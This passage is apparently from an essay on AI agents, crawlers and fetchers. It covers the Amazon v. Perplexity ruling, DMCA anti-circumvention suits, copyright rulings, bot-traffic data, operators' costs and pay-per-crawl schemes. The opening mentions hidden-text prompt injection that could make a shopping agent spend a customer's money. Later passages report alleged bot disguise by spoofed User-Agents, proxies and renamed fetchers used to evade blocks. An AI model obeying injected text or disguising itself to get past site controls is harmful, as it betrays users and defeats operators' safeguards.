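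Educated Guesswork accepts that nobody knows how to fully prevent attacks that use hidden text to control an agent. But it doubts that these attacks explain the lawsuit, since ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage and credit card fraud is easier. Even so, if an agent spent a customer's money on a stranger's purchases, the customer would probably complain to Amazon first. Disclosure would help Amazon investigate such cases, though it would not stop the model from obeying the hidden text.

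The complaint's third objection is commercial. Amazon said Comet deprived customers of the individual shopping experience the company had spent decades developing. That experience includes advertising, so Amazon's interests and its customers' can differ here.

### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, though she had indicated the question was close. She followed Power Ventures and found strong evidence that Perplexity entered the accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She counted the hours Amazon's employees spent building tools to detect and block Comet towards the $5,000 of loss that the law requires.

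Her order never took effect. She delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit put it on hold the day the delay ended, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Three judges heard the appeal on 11 June and ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion (Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*). His reasoning has three steps:

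1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, which means a person or a company. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. Under Van Buren, access means entering a computer system. Perplexity is therefore liable only if it uses the assistant to enter Amazon's computers.
3. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity receives screenshots and returns instructions, and that alone is not entry.

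The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help. They distinguished Power Ventures because the court in that case had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and focused on authorization. California's law defines access more broadly, but it also concerns whoever accesses a computer or causes the access, so Amazon's claim under that law was likely to fail too.

The rule of lenity supported the same result. If Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who told it what to buy might be accomplices, and Smith doubted that Congress meant to expose them to criminal charges.

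The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but customers had chosen to use it and might not blame Amazon. Perplexity said that Amazon's security expert had been unable to reproduce all the reported risks and that it had dealt with them. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and it was not Amazon.

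EFF called the ruling a commonsense technical reading of the law. Amazon's lawyer had offered the judges a different one, arguing that "if you sever the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer, everything stops", so the user could not be the only one accessing the site. Educated Guesswork regards this as an accident of engineering, because Perplexity could in principle ship a smaller model that ran entirely on the user's machine, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the same post also undermines Perplexity's position. A company can update its browser remotely and could use it to send requests that no user asked for, so traffic from a user's computer doesn't prove that the user is directing it.

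### The limits of the ruling

Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Amazon had authorized the visits, whether Perplexity might be liable for a tort, or whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the assistant closely enough to be entering Amazon's servers itself. In a footnote, they preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms with its users.

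In a petition quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon asked the court to reconsider, warning of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" and arguing that website owners were best placed to guard against them. The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands and the case went back to the trial court.

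Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The new complaint relies more on contract law, and in it Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that server evidence contradicts. The ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. If Amazon can disprove that finding, it could ask for a different ruling on access, but so far it has only made an accusation.

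Meanwhile, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, the AI assistant that Meta launched that month. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon said Meta had never told it that Muse would enter the store, and that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta said Muse can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. An Amazon spokesperson compared such agents to food delivery apps, which should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate".

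The comparison with delivery apps is fair, but Amazon does not always apply it to itself. Wu notes that Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature completes purchases on other retailers' websites for its customers, and some brands have complained that it listed their products without permission.

### What the ruling means for journalists and researchers

The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity because they feared that a win for Amazon would affect far more than shopping. The ACLU brief argues that Comet resembles the scrapers and browser extensions that reporters and academics use to investigate large platforms. Researchers have used such tools to study housing discrimination, election misinformation and the advertising rules of social networks. The brief argues that if a platform could make it a crime to use these tools just by objecting to them, it could stop investigations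 that embarrass it. It also quotes the hiQ court's warning that giving companies full control over the data on their platforms risks creating "information monopolies".

The ruling protects some of this work better than the rest. A newspaper that asks volunteers to install an extension in their own browsers can cite Comet, but a university that scrapes a platform from its own servers must rely on hiQ, which covers only pages open to the public. An academic who creates false accounts to test for discrimination may also face the kind of contract claim that hiQ lost.

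### Does the ruling cover a fetcher on the company's servers?

No court in these cases has ruled on a user-triggered fetcher, so the answer must be inferred. ChatGPT-User visits sites from OpenAI's own machines, so the fact that decided the Amazon case is missing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* and Ropes & Gray both advise that a company whose own servers contact a website may get a different result. OpenAI therefore probably "accesses" the site, even though a person asked it to.

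Access alone is lawful, however. An operator must also show that it was unauthorized, and for public pages hiQ makes that difficult. Combining the cases gives these probable results within the Ninth Circuit:

| Visit | Who probably accesses the site | Gate | Probable CFAA result for the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training crawler on a public page | The company | None | No violation |
| User-triggered fetcher on a public page | The company | None | No violation |
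| Agent in the user's own browser, in the user's account | The user | Login, which the user may pass | No violation, under the Amazon ruling |
| Agent in a hosted browser, in the user's account | The company | Login, which the user may pass | Possible violation once the operator has told the company to stop |

The CFAA therefore does little to separate training from browsing. Training crawlers and fetchers are both probably safe on public pages, whether or not a person requested the page. The risk differs only behind a login, where it depends on where the software runs. If a hosted agent and a local agent made the same purchase for the same customer, only the hosted one would put its developer at risk.

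The design that is safest under the CFAA is also the hardest for site operators to detect. This gives developers a legal reason to send requests from their customers' home connections instead of data centres with published addresses.

Wu proposes a test based on whose purpose the software serves. A company would inherit its user's permission as long as it did only what the user had asked, wherever its servers were, and would lose that permission if it used the visit for its own purposes. Under this test, a hosted agent could buy the kettle, but the company could not also copy the user's order history for a commercial project. Training on pages that the agent opened would probably fail the test unless the user had agreed to it. Wu concedes that a platform never sees what the user asked for, but thinks it could examine the software's requests and get the rest in court proceedings. Getting this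 information through the courts would be slow and expensive.

Cases about public websites are harder when a firewall blocks bots but admits people. LinkedIn blocked scrapers this way, but the hiQ court saw no closed gate. Wu describes a block aimed at software, rather than at the user's password, as "a terms-of-service limit dressed in code". The Supreme Court left open what counts as a gate, so a court outside the Ninth Circuit could decide that a firewall is one.

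### Signs and locks under the DMCA

Section 1201 deals with such barriers more directly. It forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, which includes avoiding or bypassing the measure. A measure qualifies if it ordinarily requires a visitor to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Anyone injured can sue, and a court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted each page as a separate act, these damages would be at least $200 million for a million pages.

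The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns PCMag and Mashable, tried to apply this rule to robots.txt, accusing OpenAI of circumventing the file by scraping pages it disallowed. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which asks people not to walk on a lawn but doesn't control whether they can. A crawler that never reads robots.txt receives the same page as one that does, so ignoring the file doesn't bypass any access control. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, supports Stein's view by stating that the rules are not a form of access authorization.

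Under the ruling, ignoring robots.txt is not circumvention for either a training crawler such as GPTBot or a fetcher such as ChatGPT-User. An operator who wants protection under section 1201 needs a measure that actually stops the visitor.

Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, in the same court, involved such a barrier. Reddit sued in October 2025, accusing SerpApi, Perplexity and other companies of evading Google's bot-blocking system to take Reddit posts from Google's search results. Google has made similar accusations. According to allegations quoted in Educated Guesswork, SerpApi advised customers to send false User-Agent strings, change IP addresses and use proxies to look like ordinary users. In 2026 the court held that a system can control access even if it lets people in freely and stops only bots.

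The statute's wording fits that result reasonably well, since the visitor's software has to pass a test before it receives the page. MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about World of Warcraft, is an older precedent for it. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect bots on players' computers and keep them out of the game. The Ninth Circuit held that Warden controlled access to the game's live world, even though any paying player without a bot could enter, and that selling a bot designed to evade Warden violated section 1201. It also held that Blizzard did not need to show that the bot's users had infringed its copyright.

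The objection is that a system open to the whole public hardly controls access. Anyone with a browser could read the Reddit posts on Google's pages, and the system limited only how they did it. If that is enough for section 1201, a site operator could use the statute to dictate which software its readers use. The Ninth Circuit declined to let Amazon do that under the CFAA. Reddit must also satisfy the statute's phrase "with the authority of the copyright owner". Reddit's users own their posts, and the system belongs to Google, so it isn't obvious that anyone with rights in a post authorized the barrier. The ruling decided only which claims could continue, and Reddit would still have to prove its allegations.

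Google brought its own section 1201 case against SerpApi in a federal court in California in December 2025. Educated Guesswork, writing after the June 2026 argument in Amazon's appeal, described both lawsuits as under way. Google's position is simpler than Reddit's in one respect, because Google is protecting its own pages with its own system, though other people own much of the copyrighted material on them.

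If other courts follow the Reddit ruling, it will matter more to fetchers than the CFAA does. If a firewall blocked a fetcher and the fetcher returned under a browser's name, as Cloudflare alleged of Perplexity, the site's operator could argue that the firewall was a technical measure and the change of name a bypass. A user's request for the page would not be a defence. A browser agent that solves a proof-of-work puzzle is harder to accuse of circumvention, because it does what the site requires for access.

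### Copyright in training and in answers

Section 1201 governs how a company gets past a barrier, while ordinary copyright law governs the copies it makes. Most disputes over the copies depend on fair use, for which courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market.

Two rulings from San Francisco in June 2025 favoured AI training. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup, who had also decided X's case against Bright Data, held that training Claude on books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He also allowed Anthropic to buy and scan printed books, but not to build a library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had not shown that its Llama models harmed their market. However,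 he thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, since models can flood the market with competing works.

In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas went the other way in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, rejecting Ross's fair use defence. Ross had copied summaries of court cases from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a search tool. The tool did not generate text, but it was meant for the same customers as Westlaw.

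None of these cases was about crawling websites, but Alsup's approach is still useful for crawling because he judged how Anthropic got its copies separately from what it did with them. A company that copies a free public page is in a better position than one that downloads pirated books, but a company that disguised its crawler to get past a firewall might not be.

Answers based on retrieved pages raise a different problem because they can pass the source text on to readers. In the training cases, the plaintiffs had not shown that the models reproduced their books for users. Meta's experts could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of the books. An assistant that has just fetched an article has the full text and can easily repeat or closely paraphrase it.

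In Advance Local Media v. Cohere, publishers accused the AI company Cohere of giving its users copies and close summaries of their articles. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that they were too different from the originals to infringe. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused, because some of the summaries allegedly followed an article's structure and wording as well as its facts. She did not decide whether the summaries were fair use. In a May 2025 report, the US Copyright Office had suggested that the fair use defence would be weaker for retrieval than for training, especially where a system summarises news articles instead of linking to them.

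The copy that a fetcher makes to answer a user's question is easier to defend. In Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that the copies a browser automatically stores while someone views a web page are fair use. The comparison with a browser is weaker for a company that keeps the page to answer other customers, as it is under the European exception for temporary copies.

Copyright law can favour training over fetching. Training least resembles browsing, but two judges have found it to be fair use, whereas an answer fetched for one reader may compete directly with the page it came from. Whether such an answer infringes depends largely on what it repeats. Copyright does not protect facts or a bare list of ingredients, so an assistant that reads a recipe page and reports the quantities of flour and butter probably does not infringe. It may infringe if it also repeats the cook's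 account of learning the recipe from her grandmother.

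## What automated access costs and who pays

A site operator pays for automated visits as they happen, while court cases about copying take years. The operator pays for bandwidth and computing, staff time when servers slow down or fail, and blocking unwanted visitors. The operator may also lose income when people read an AI answer instead of visiting the site. Training crawlers probably cause more of the load, while fetchers and search crawlers probably cause more of the lost income.

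### How much traffic is automated

In early June 2026, bots made 57.4 percent of web page requests on Cloudflare's network, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not reach half until the end of 2027. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, gives a figure of 65 percent for October, probably on the same measure.

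TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) also uses Cloudflare's data but puts the bot share at only 35.5 percent for the third quarter, because it counts requests of every kind. A browser sends about 71 requests to show a typical desktop page, while a crawler often requests only the page itself, so counting images and scripts raises people's share of the total.

Other companies measure bots' share of traffic differently. Fastly's *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) attributes 49 percent of all requests in January to bots, and 60 percent of those that reached origin servers. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* puts the share at 34 percent, counting page views by programs it recognises and giving a small blog the same weight as a busy shop.

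Most of these bots have no declared connection with AI. SEOmator reports that in Cloudflare's October data, AI bots made 6.3 percent of requests and mixed-purpose crawlers, such as Googlebot, made another 4 percent. Known Agents classes 29 percent of bot page views as AI-related, or about a tenth of all page views. On Fastly's network, verified AI bots sent less than 0.1 percent of requests in January, but Fastly could not verify 99 percent of bots, and some of those may also collect text for AI companies.

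The split between training and user-triggered visits depends on how each company defines them. In SEOmator's October figures, 43.8 percent of AI bot requests were for training, 39.2 percent came from mixed-purpose crawlers, 11.6 percent were for search and 3.9 percent followed a user's request. Fastly (2026) reports 85 percent crawlers and 15 percent fetchers for May. These two sets of figures are closer than they look, because Fastly has counted OpenAI's search crawler as a fetcher, and Cloudflare's search and user-triggered shares also total about 15 percent.

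The mix of crawlers and fetchers varies a lot between sites. In Fastly's data for mid-2025, crawlers made more than 90 percent of AI requests to commerce, healthcare and public sector sites, while fetchers made most of those to education and media sites (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The trend in training crawls varies too. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that training rose from 22 percent of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52 percent in June 2026. But TollBit, which works mainly with publishers, found that training crawls fell by about 15 percent between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while bots retrieving pages for answers rose by about 33 percent, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.

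Browser agents are growing fastest, but from a very small base. HUMAN Security, a bot detection company quoted by Fortune, reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms had grown 7,851 percent in a year. But Known Agents finds that they account for no more than about 0.2 percent of page views in any category of website. The average agent session lasts two minutes and covers about 15 pages.

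### Servers and staff time

Crawlers cost the Wikimedia Foundation more than readers do, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by foundation staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025). The foundation's regional data centres store copies of recently opened pages. Requests for other pages go to a core data centre, which uses more resources. Crawlers make many of these requests because they read in bulk.

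Bots made about 35 percent of page views but at least 65 percent of the most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to need a core data centre. The staff found this during a system migration, when they noticed that only a fraction of the expensive traffic ran JavaScript the way browsers normally do. The test does not distinguish bots by purpose. Mueller and colleagues attribute most of the growth in traffic to bots collecting training data and other material for AI, and reading in bulk fits that explanation. But some of the 65 percent could be fetchers, which don't run scripts either.

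Wikimedia's bandwidth use for images, videos and other media grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025, mostly because of automated programs. This growth left less capacity for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few of its connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

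The foundation's engineers also spend time blocking crawlers before they slow the sites for readers. Crawlers even visit its code review platform and bug tracker, which have little to do with encyclopaedia articles.

A Wikipedia editor, HaeB, replied that Wikimedia had caused some of this itself. The foundation has long offered its text in bulk dumps, but had not published a dump of the media files on Wikimedia Commons for over a decade. Anyone who wanted all 144 million files therefore had to request them one at a time. Wikimedia's updated robot policy asks crawlers to download no more than 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. Even if the files averaged only one megabyte, a crawler that followed this limit would need almost a year and a half to copy them all.

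Mueller answered that crawlers also take pages available in dumps, because a company that scrapes the whole web would rather use one tool everywhere than a special method for Wikimedia. Both explanations are probably right. A media dump would help researchers, but it would not stop crawlers that don't check for one.

Smaller organisations have also reported costs from AI crawlers. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, said in July 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes of zipped pages in a single month, including almost 10 terabytes in one day, at a cost of more than $5,000. Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting service SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that dealing with aggressive AI crawlers took 20 to 100 percent of his working time in any given week.

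Libraries and museums have had outages too. The Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members store research papers, surveyed repositories in 2025. More than 90 percent of respondents said aggressive bots visited them, usually more than once a week, and often caused slowdowns or outages. The GLAM-E Lab, a research project on cultural heritage and law, surveyed 43 institutions the same year. Thirty-nine had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those blamed AI training bots. Institutions with a bot problem are more likely to answer such surveys, and they often can't prove from server logs what a bot was for.

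User-triggered fetches are also costly to serve. In Fastly's data for May 2026, more than 51 percent of AI requests reached the origin server, compared with less than 9 percent of human requests. Fastly reported in January that 57 percent of fetchers' requests were for material that the CDN had not stored or could not store, such as live scores. A fetcher's request therefore costs the operator about as much as a crawler's, and many can arrive at once. According to SiliconANGLE, Fastly saw fetchers send one site 39,000 requests a minute in 2025, more than any crawler's peak rate.

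Automated access may also slow pages for readers. A CDN has limited space for stored copies of pages and drops some to make room for others, as Cloudflare's *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* explains. If a crawler fills that space with pages nobody else wants, a reader who opens a popular page may have to wait for the origin server. In an experiment cited by Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues sent simulated AI traffic through a standard caching program. The share of requests that the program could not answer from stored copies doubled when AI made up a quarter of the traffic and tripled when AI made up all of it.

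Blocking adds work and expense. Someone has to maintain the rules, commercial bot detection costs money, and readers sometimes have to get through challenge pages. The operator also pays a little to refuse each request. In October, 38.9 percent of crawler requests in Cloudflare's data ended in a type of error that includes refusals and missing pages, up from 33.1 percent in January, according to SEOmator. Chen and colleagues found that a failed fetch of a small page used about as many tokens as a successful one, so the AI company's customers bear part of the cost.

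### Pages taken for each visitor sent back

Cloudflare publishes a crawl-to-refer ratio, which is the number of pages a company's bots request for each visitor its products send back. The table gives SEOmator's monthly figures for 2026, rounded where necessary.

| Company | January | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 22 | 50 | 29,943 | No visitors counted |
| Perplexity | 111 | 138 | 295 | 4,049 |
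| OpenAI | 1,308 | 1,065 | 255 | 782 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 12,873 | 1,913 | 484 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Microsoft's ratio in October was 39. DataDome, another bot detection company, counted 9 billion requests from Meta's AI bots in the second quarter of 2026 and no visitors in return, according to TechRadar's *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests*. That was about half of the 17.7 billion AI agent requests reported by DataDome (2026).

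The ratio combines largely unrelated activities. A training crawler cannot send visitors back, as PPC Land points out, so a company that trains heavily will have a high ratio even if its chatbot often links to sources. Google's ratio is low because ordinary search results still send most of the web's visitors. According to SEOmator, Anthropic's ratio fell because Claude began sending more people to its sources, not because ClaudeBot crawled less. Mistral's ratio rose after its fetcher became much more active, and Perplexity's rose after its search crawler did.

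Uncounted referrals can also inflate the ratio. Cloudflare counts a visitor only if the browser sends a Referer header naming the site the person came from, and in October visits from ChatGPT largely stopped including it. SEOmator could see this on its own site because ChatGPT also tags its links. The header was present on 149 of 274 tagged visits from ChatGPT in the week of 13 September, but on 3 of 601 in the week of 18 October. OpenAI's ratio therefore more than doubled from 340 in September, while ChatGPT was sending SEOmator more visitors.

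When Cloudflare reported a very high ratio for Anthropic in September 2025, the company said it could not confirm the numbers and that its new search feature was bringing sites rapidly growing traffic, according to Dataconomy (2025). Anthropic's ratio later fell, which is consistent with its claim of growing traffic. Cloudflare also found in August 2025 that the companies' ratios were much closer together on news sites than on the web as a whole.

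As a rough check, Known Agents reports that AI-related bots make about 10 percent of page views on its sites, while visits from AI chatbots make up 0.1 percent of human page views. The bots therefore open about 150 pages for every page view that a chatbot sends, though the ratio could be between 100 and 300 because the 0.1 percent is rounded. This estimate also misses chatbot visits that arrive without a referrer or tag.

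No public ratio of clicks to fetches covers user-triggered fetches alone, which would be the fairest test of whether an assistant works like a browser. DataDome figures reported by Digiday suggest that ChatGPT's ratio has been improving. ChatGPT-User visited sites 6 percent less in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first, while people clicked through from ChatGPT 17 percent more, so clicks per fetch rose by about a quarter.

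### Visits that answers replace

Some of the best evidence on lost visits comes from Google's AI summaries, which appear above the search results. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults. They clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of searches that produced a summary, compared with 15 percent of searches that did not. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of those searches that produced one. Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of questions than others, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap.

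Wikipedia has also lost readers, with the Wikimedia Foundation reporting in 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent compared with the same months of 2024 (FlowingData, 2025). The foundation had first corrected its counts to exclude bot traffic, mostly from Brazil, that its old detection methods had counted as human. It blamed the fall on generative AI and social media, particularly on search engines that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's text. Wikipedia carries no advertisements, but it recruits its editors and donors from among its readers.

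Weiss and colleagues write that human traffic has fallen by as much as 40 percent in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. That figure is the worst case, and it comes from Cloudflare, which sells the tools that publishers buy in response. Cloudflare's data also can't separate readers lost to AI from readers lost to social media or a rival site.

These losses are mostly unrelated to server load, because Google can answer from its search index without a new visit to the site. Blocking a user-triggered fetcher may not bring the reader back, since the assistant can use another site to answer.

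### The bill for a million requests

Suppose a recipe site receives a million requests from AI bots in a month.

**Bandwidth.** The median homepage that Chen and colleagues measured was 158 kilobytes, so a million pages a month come to 158 gigabytes. Read the Docs paid just under 7 cents a gigabyte for its 73 terabytes. At that price, the month's bandwidth costs about $11. If every bot downloaded the full 2.3 megabytes of a typical desktop page, the bandwidth would cost about $158.

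**Computing.** The cost depends mainly on whether the requests bunch together. By Fastly's figures, about 510,000 of the million requests reach the origin server, the same number that would reach it from 5.7 million human requests. Spread evenly over the month, that is one request every five seconds, which a modest server can handle. At 39,000 requests a minute, a rate Fastly once recorded, the whole million would arrive in 26 minutes and could take the site offline.

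**Staff time.** Two hours of an administrator's time at $50 an hour, both assumed figures, cost $100.

About 15 percent of AI requests come from fetchers and search crawlers, so about 150,000 of the million requests help answer users' questions. Pew's figures suggest that searches with an AI summary lead to about 7 fewer website visits per 100 searches. If the same rate applies to these requests, the site loses about 10,500 page views. At an assumed $10 of advertising revenue per thousand page views, the site loses about $105.

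The same calculation gives different results for an ad-free volunteer reference site and a news publisher. Fetchers make most of the AI requests to media sites, so 60 percent of the publisher's million requests in the table are assumed to be used to produce answers.

| Monthly cost | Recipe site | Volunteer site | News publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | $11 | $11 | $11 |
| Staff time | $100 | Two unpaid hours | $100 |
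| Page views lost | 10,500 | 10,500 | 42,000 |
| Advertising lost | $105 | None | $420 |

Bandwidth is the smallest cost for all three sites. On the recipe site, lost advertising exceeds the bandwidth cost once 0.7 percent of the answer-related requests replace a page view. For the publisher, lost advertising is the largest cost, and the table doesn't include lost subscriptions.

The volunteer site mainly loses staff time and readers who might have become contributors. Its bandwidth bill can also grow quickly if crawlers download large files instead of pages. A million 10-megabyte downloads would cost about $685, and Read the Docs' bill came from large downloads like these.

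The least certain number is the share of requests that replace a visit. The losses could be much smaller than $105, because some people who ask a chatbot a question would never have opened the site, or much larger, because a service may use one fetched copy to answer many people and an index can supply answers for months. The bandwidth estimate is firmer, and it suggests that ordinary website operators who complain about bots have more to fear from sudden surges and lost readers than from the monthly data bill.

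### Who pays now

The operator pays most of these costs first, but seldom bears them alone.

| Cost | Pays first | May also pay |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth and computing | Operator | The CDN, if the operator has a free or fixed-price plan |
| Outages and staff time | Operator or volunteers | Readers, through slow pages |
| Blocking | Operator | Readers who face challenge pages, and AI customers charged for failed fetches |
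| Lost visits | Operator | Writers, and readers if the site closes or adds a paywall |
| Producing the answer | AI company | Its subscribers and API customers |

An AI company spends money on every page it reads, but none of that money goes to the site unless the two have an agreement. Site operators have tried several ways to change this.

### Licences

Large publishers mostly negotiate licences. News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI in May 2024. It lets OpenAI use current and archived articles to answer questions and improve its products. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for using OpenAI's technology.

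Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023, according to Weiss and colleagues, who say the deals are unlikely to fully replace publishers' lost income. That is very few deals compared with the number of websites that AI companies crawl. A licence doesn't bring readers back either. TollBit found that click-through rates from AI services fell in late 2025 even for publishers with licences, Digiday reported.

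The Wikimedia Foundation publishes its text under an open licence, so a company that follows the licence's terms needs no further permission to use it. Through Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation instead charges heavy users for a reliable supply of data in a convenient form, which also keeps their crawlers off the public site. By March 2026 its customers included Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. In *Mining the commons*, Khattar and Kostakis (2026) observe that the deals can be read narrowly as cost recovery, but they see a larger problem in a few rich companies turning volunteers' work into proprietary models.

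Wikimedia Enterprise can recover server costs, but it does not replace lost readers. Its bargaining position is also weak, because a customer who dislikes the price can go back to scraping unless Wikimedia can detect and limit it. HaeB noted in April 2025 that Enterprise did not sell access to Commons media files, which accounted for much of the extra traffic.

### Paying for each page

HTTP has had a status code for payment, 402, since the 1990s, but its standards reserved the code for future use. Cloudflare began using it in July 2025 for a trial service called pay per crawl.

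1. A crawler that has registered with Cloudflare requests a page and proves its identity with a signature.
2. Cloudflare replies with code 402 and a header stating the operator's price.
3. If the crawler accepts, it repeats the request with a header agreeing to that price. It can also state the most it will pay in its first request and skip the exchange.
4. Cloudflare sends the page, charges the AI company and passes the money to the operator.

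An operator can let some crawlers in free, charge others and refuse the rest. TollBit offers a similar service, which sends AI bots to a separate paywall. Bots' requests to that paywall rose by about 360 percent from the first to the second quarter of 2025, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots*. The increase shows that more sites had begun asking bots for payment, but it doesn't show that the bots paid.

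Fastly, a partner of TollBit, says that paid transactions through the service rose 32-fold during 2025 and that hundreds of publishers now receive money. It gives no amounts, and the total could still be small if it started from a small number.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, standardises the terms instead of the payment. An operator adds a line to robots.txt with the address of a machine-readable file that lists the terms for each use. These can be free use with attribution, a subscription, a fee for each crawl or a fee for each answer that uses the page. A non-profit collective is meant to negotiate for its members, much as music societies do for songwriters. Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and People Inc. supported the launch, but no large AI company did.

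Crawlers can ignore a price set through RSL (Really Simple Licensing) as easily as they can ignore any other rule in robots.txt. A 402 (Payment Required) reply does withhold the page, but only from bots that the site operator can recognise. Unless detection works well, charging therefore gives AI companies a reason to disguise their bots.

### What a fee per fetch misses

Because AI services can answer several customers from one stored copy, a fee for each fetch undercounts how often they use a page.

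If 7 percent of answers replace a page view worth one cent, the recipe site loses an average of 0.07 cents in advertising per answer. A fee of 0.07 cents per fetch covers that loss if each fetch serves one person. If each fetch serves 20 people, the fee would have to be 1.4 cents, but the operator has no way to learn how many people each fetch serves. Training is the extreme case, because a company can collect a page once and use what the model learned from it for years.

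A fee per answer, as RSL allows, would avoid this problem, but only the AI company knows how many answers used a page. It would have to report that number honestly or let someone audit its records. Companies would also have to decide what counts as use when an answer draws on six pages and quotes only one.

A fee on each fetch may also give users older answers, because a company that pays every time it opens a page has a reason to keep copies longer. Longer storage reduces the load on the server. It might suit an archive, but not a newspaper that has just corrected a story.

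### Who gains from fees

Charging for access could strengthen the largest AI companies. They can afford licences that a start-up or a university cannot. They also have copies of much of the web that they collected free when most sites were open to them, whereas a new company would have to pay for that material.

Google has a further advantage because few operators would risk charging it. Googlebot gathers pages for both search and AI products, so refusing an unpaid visit could remove an operator's pages from search, and Weiss and colleagues put Google's share of referrals at about 88 percent. Cloudflare estimates that Google sees about twice as much of the web as the leading AI companies do. Cloudflare has an interest in this argument, since it would like Google to separate its crawlers, but operators face the same risk whatever Cloudflare's motives.

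Fees favour publishers whose names AI companies want in their answers. News Corp can negotiate, while the owner of a recipe site must accept whatever the market pays. Even if every bot paid the break-even fee of 0.07 cents for each of the 150,000 answer-related requests, the site would receive $105 a month. An AI company could also avoid the fee by taking a similar recipe from another site. A collective licence might help small sites, but the collective would have to persuade AI companies to join and then divide the money fairly.

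Weiss and colleagues argue that publishers got better deals because blocking gave them leverage. That is plausible for a publisher with exclusive reporting, but less so for a site whose information is available in many other places.

### Charging for a person's own reading

The argument for charging AI companies for access is strongest when a company collects pages for its own purposes. It is weaker when someone asks an assistant to open one public page, because that person could have opened it in a browser for free. The fee would then be a charge for using an assistant instead of a browser. It would apply even when a blind reader has an assistant describe a page, or when a newspaper's subscriber has one open an article they have already paid for. The AI company would probably pass the cost on to users, who might then pay for reading that used to be free, or ask fewer questions.

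Small fees can add up when software chooses the pages. At 0.07 cents a page, a report that draws on 300 pages would cost 21 cents, which many users would not notice. At one cent a page it would cost $3, and an assistant might choose sources by price. Public health advice and government pages could stay free, but a student comparing newspapers might see only those that charged least.

Operators can reply that free pages cost money to produce, that they fund them through advertisements or in the hope of selling subscriptions, and that a fetcher brings neither ad revenue nor a potential subscriber. They are also entitled to charge every reader, so charging one class of visitor is not obviously worse. But a paywall applies the same rule to all readers, whereas a fee on assistants lets the operator decide which software people may read with.

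How strong the objection is depends on what the assistant does. A browser agent on the user's own computer can load the page with its advertisements and costs the site no more than a visit by the user, so a fee would be hard to justify by cost. There is a reasonable case for letting a server-side fetcher read a page for free if it discards the page after one answer, although the site operator could still limit its request rate. If the company running the assistant reuses the page for other customers, the operator has a better case for charging.

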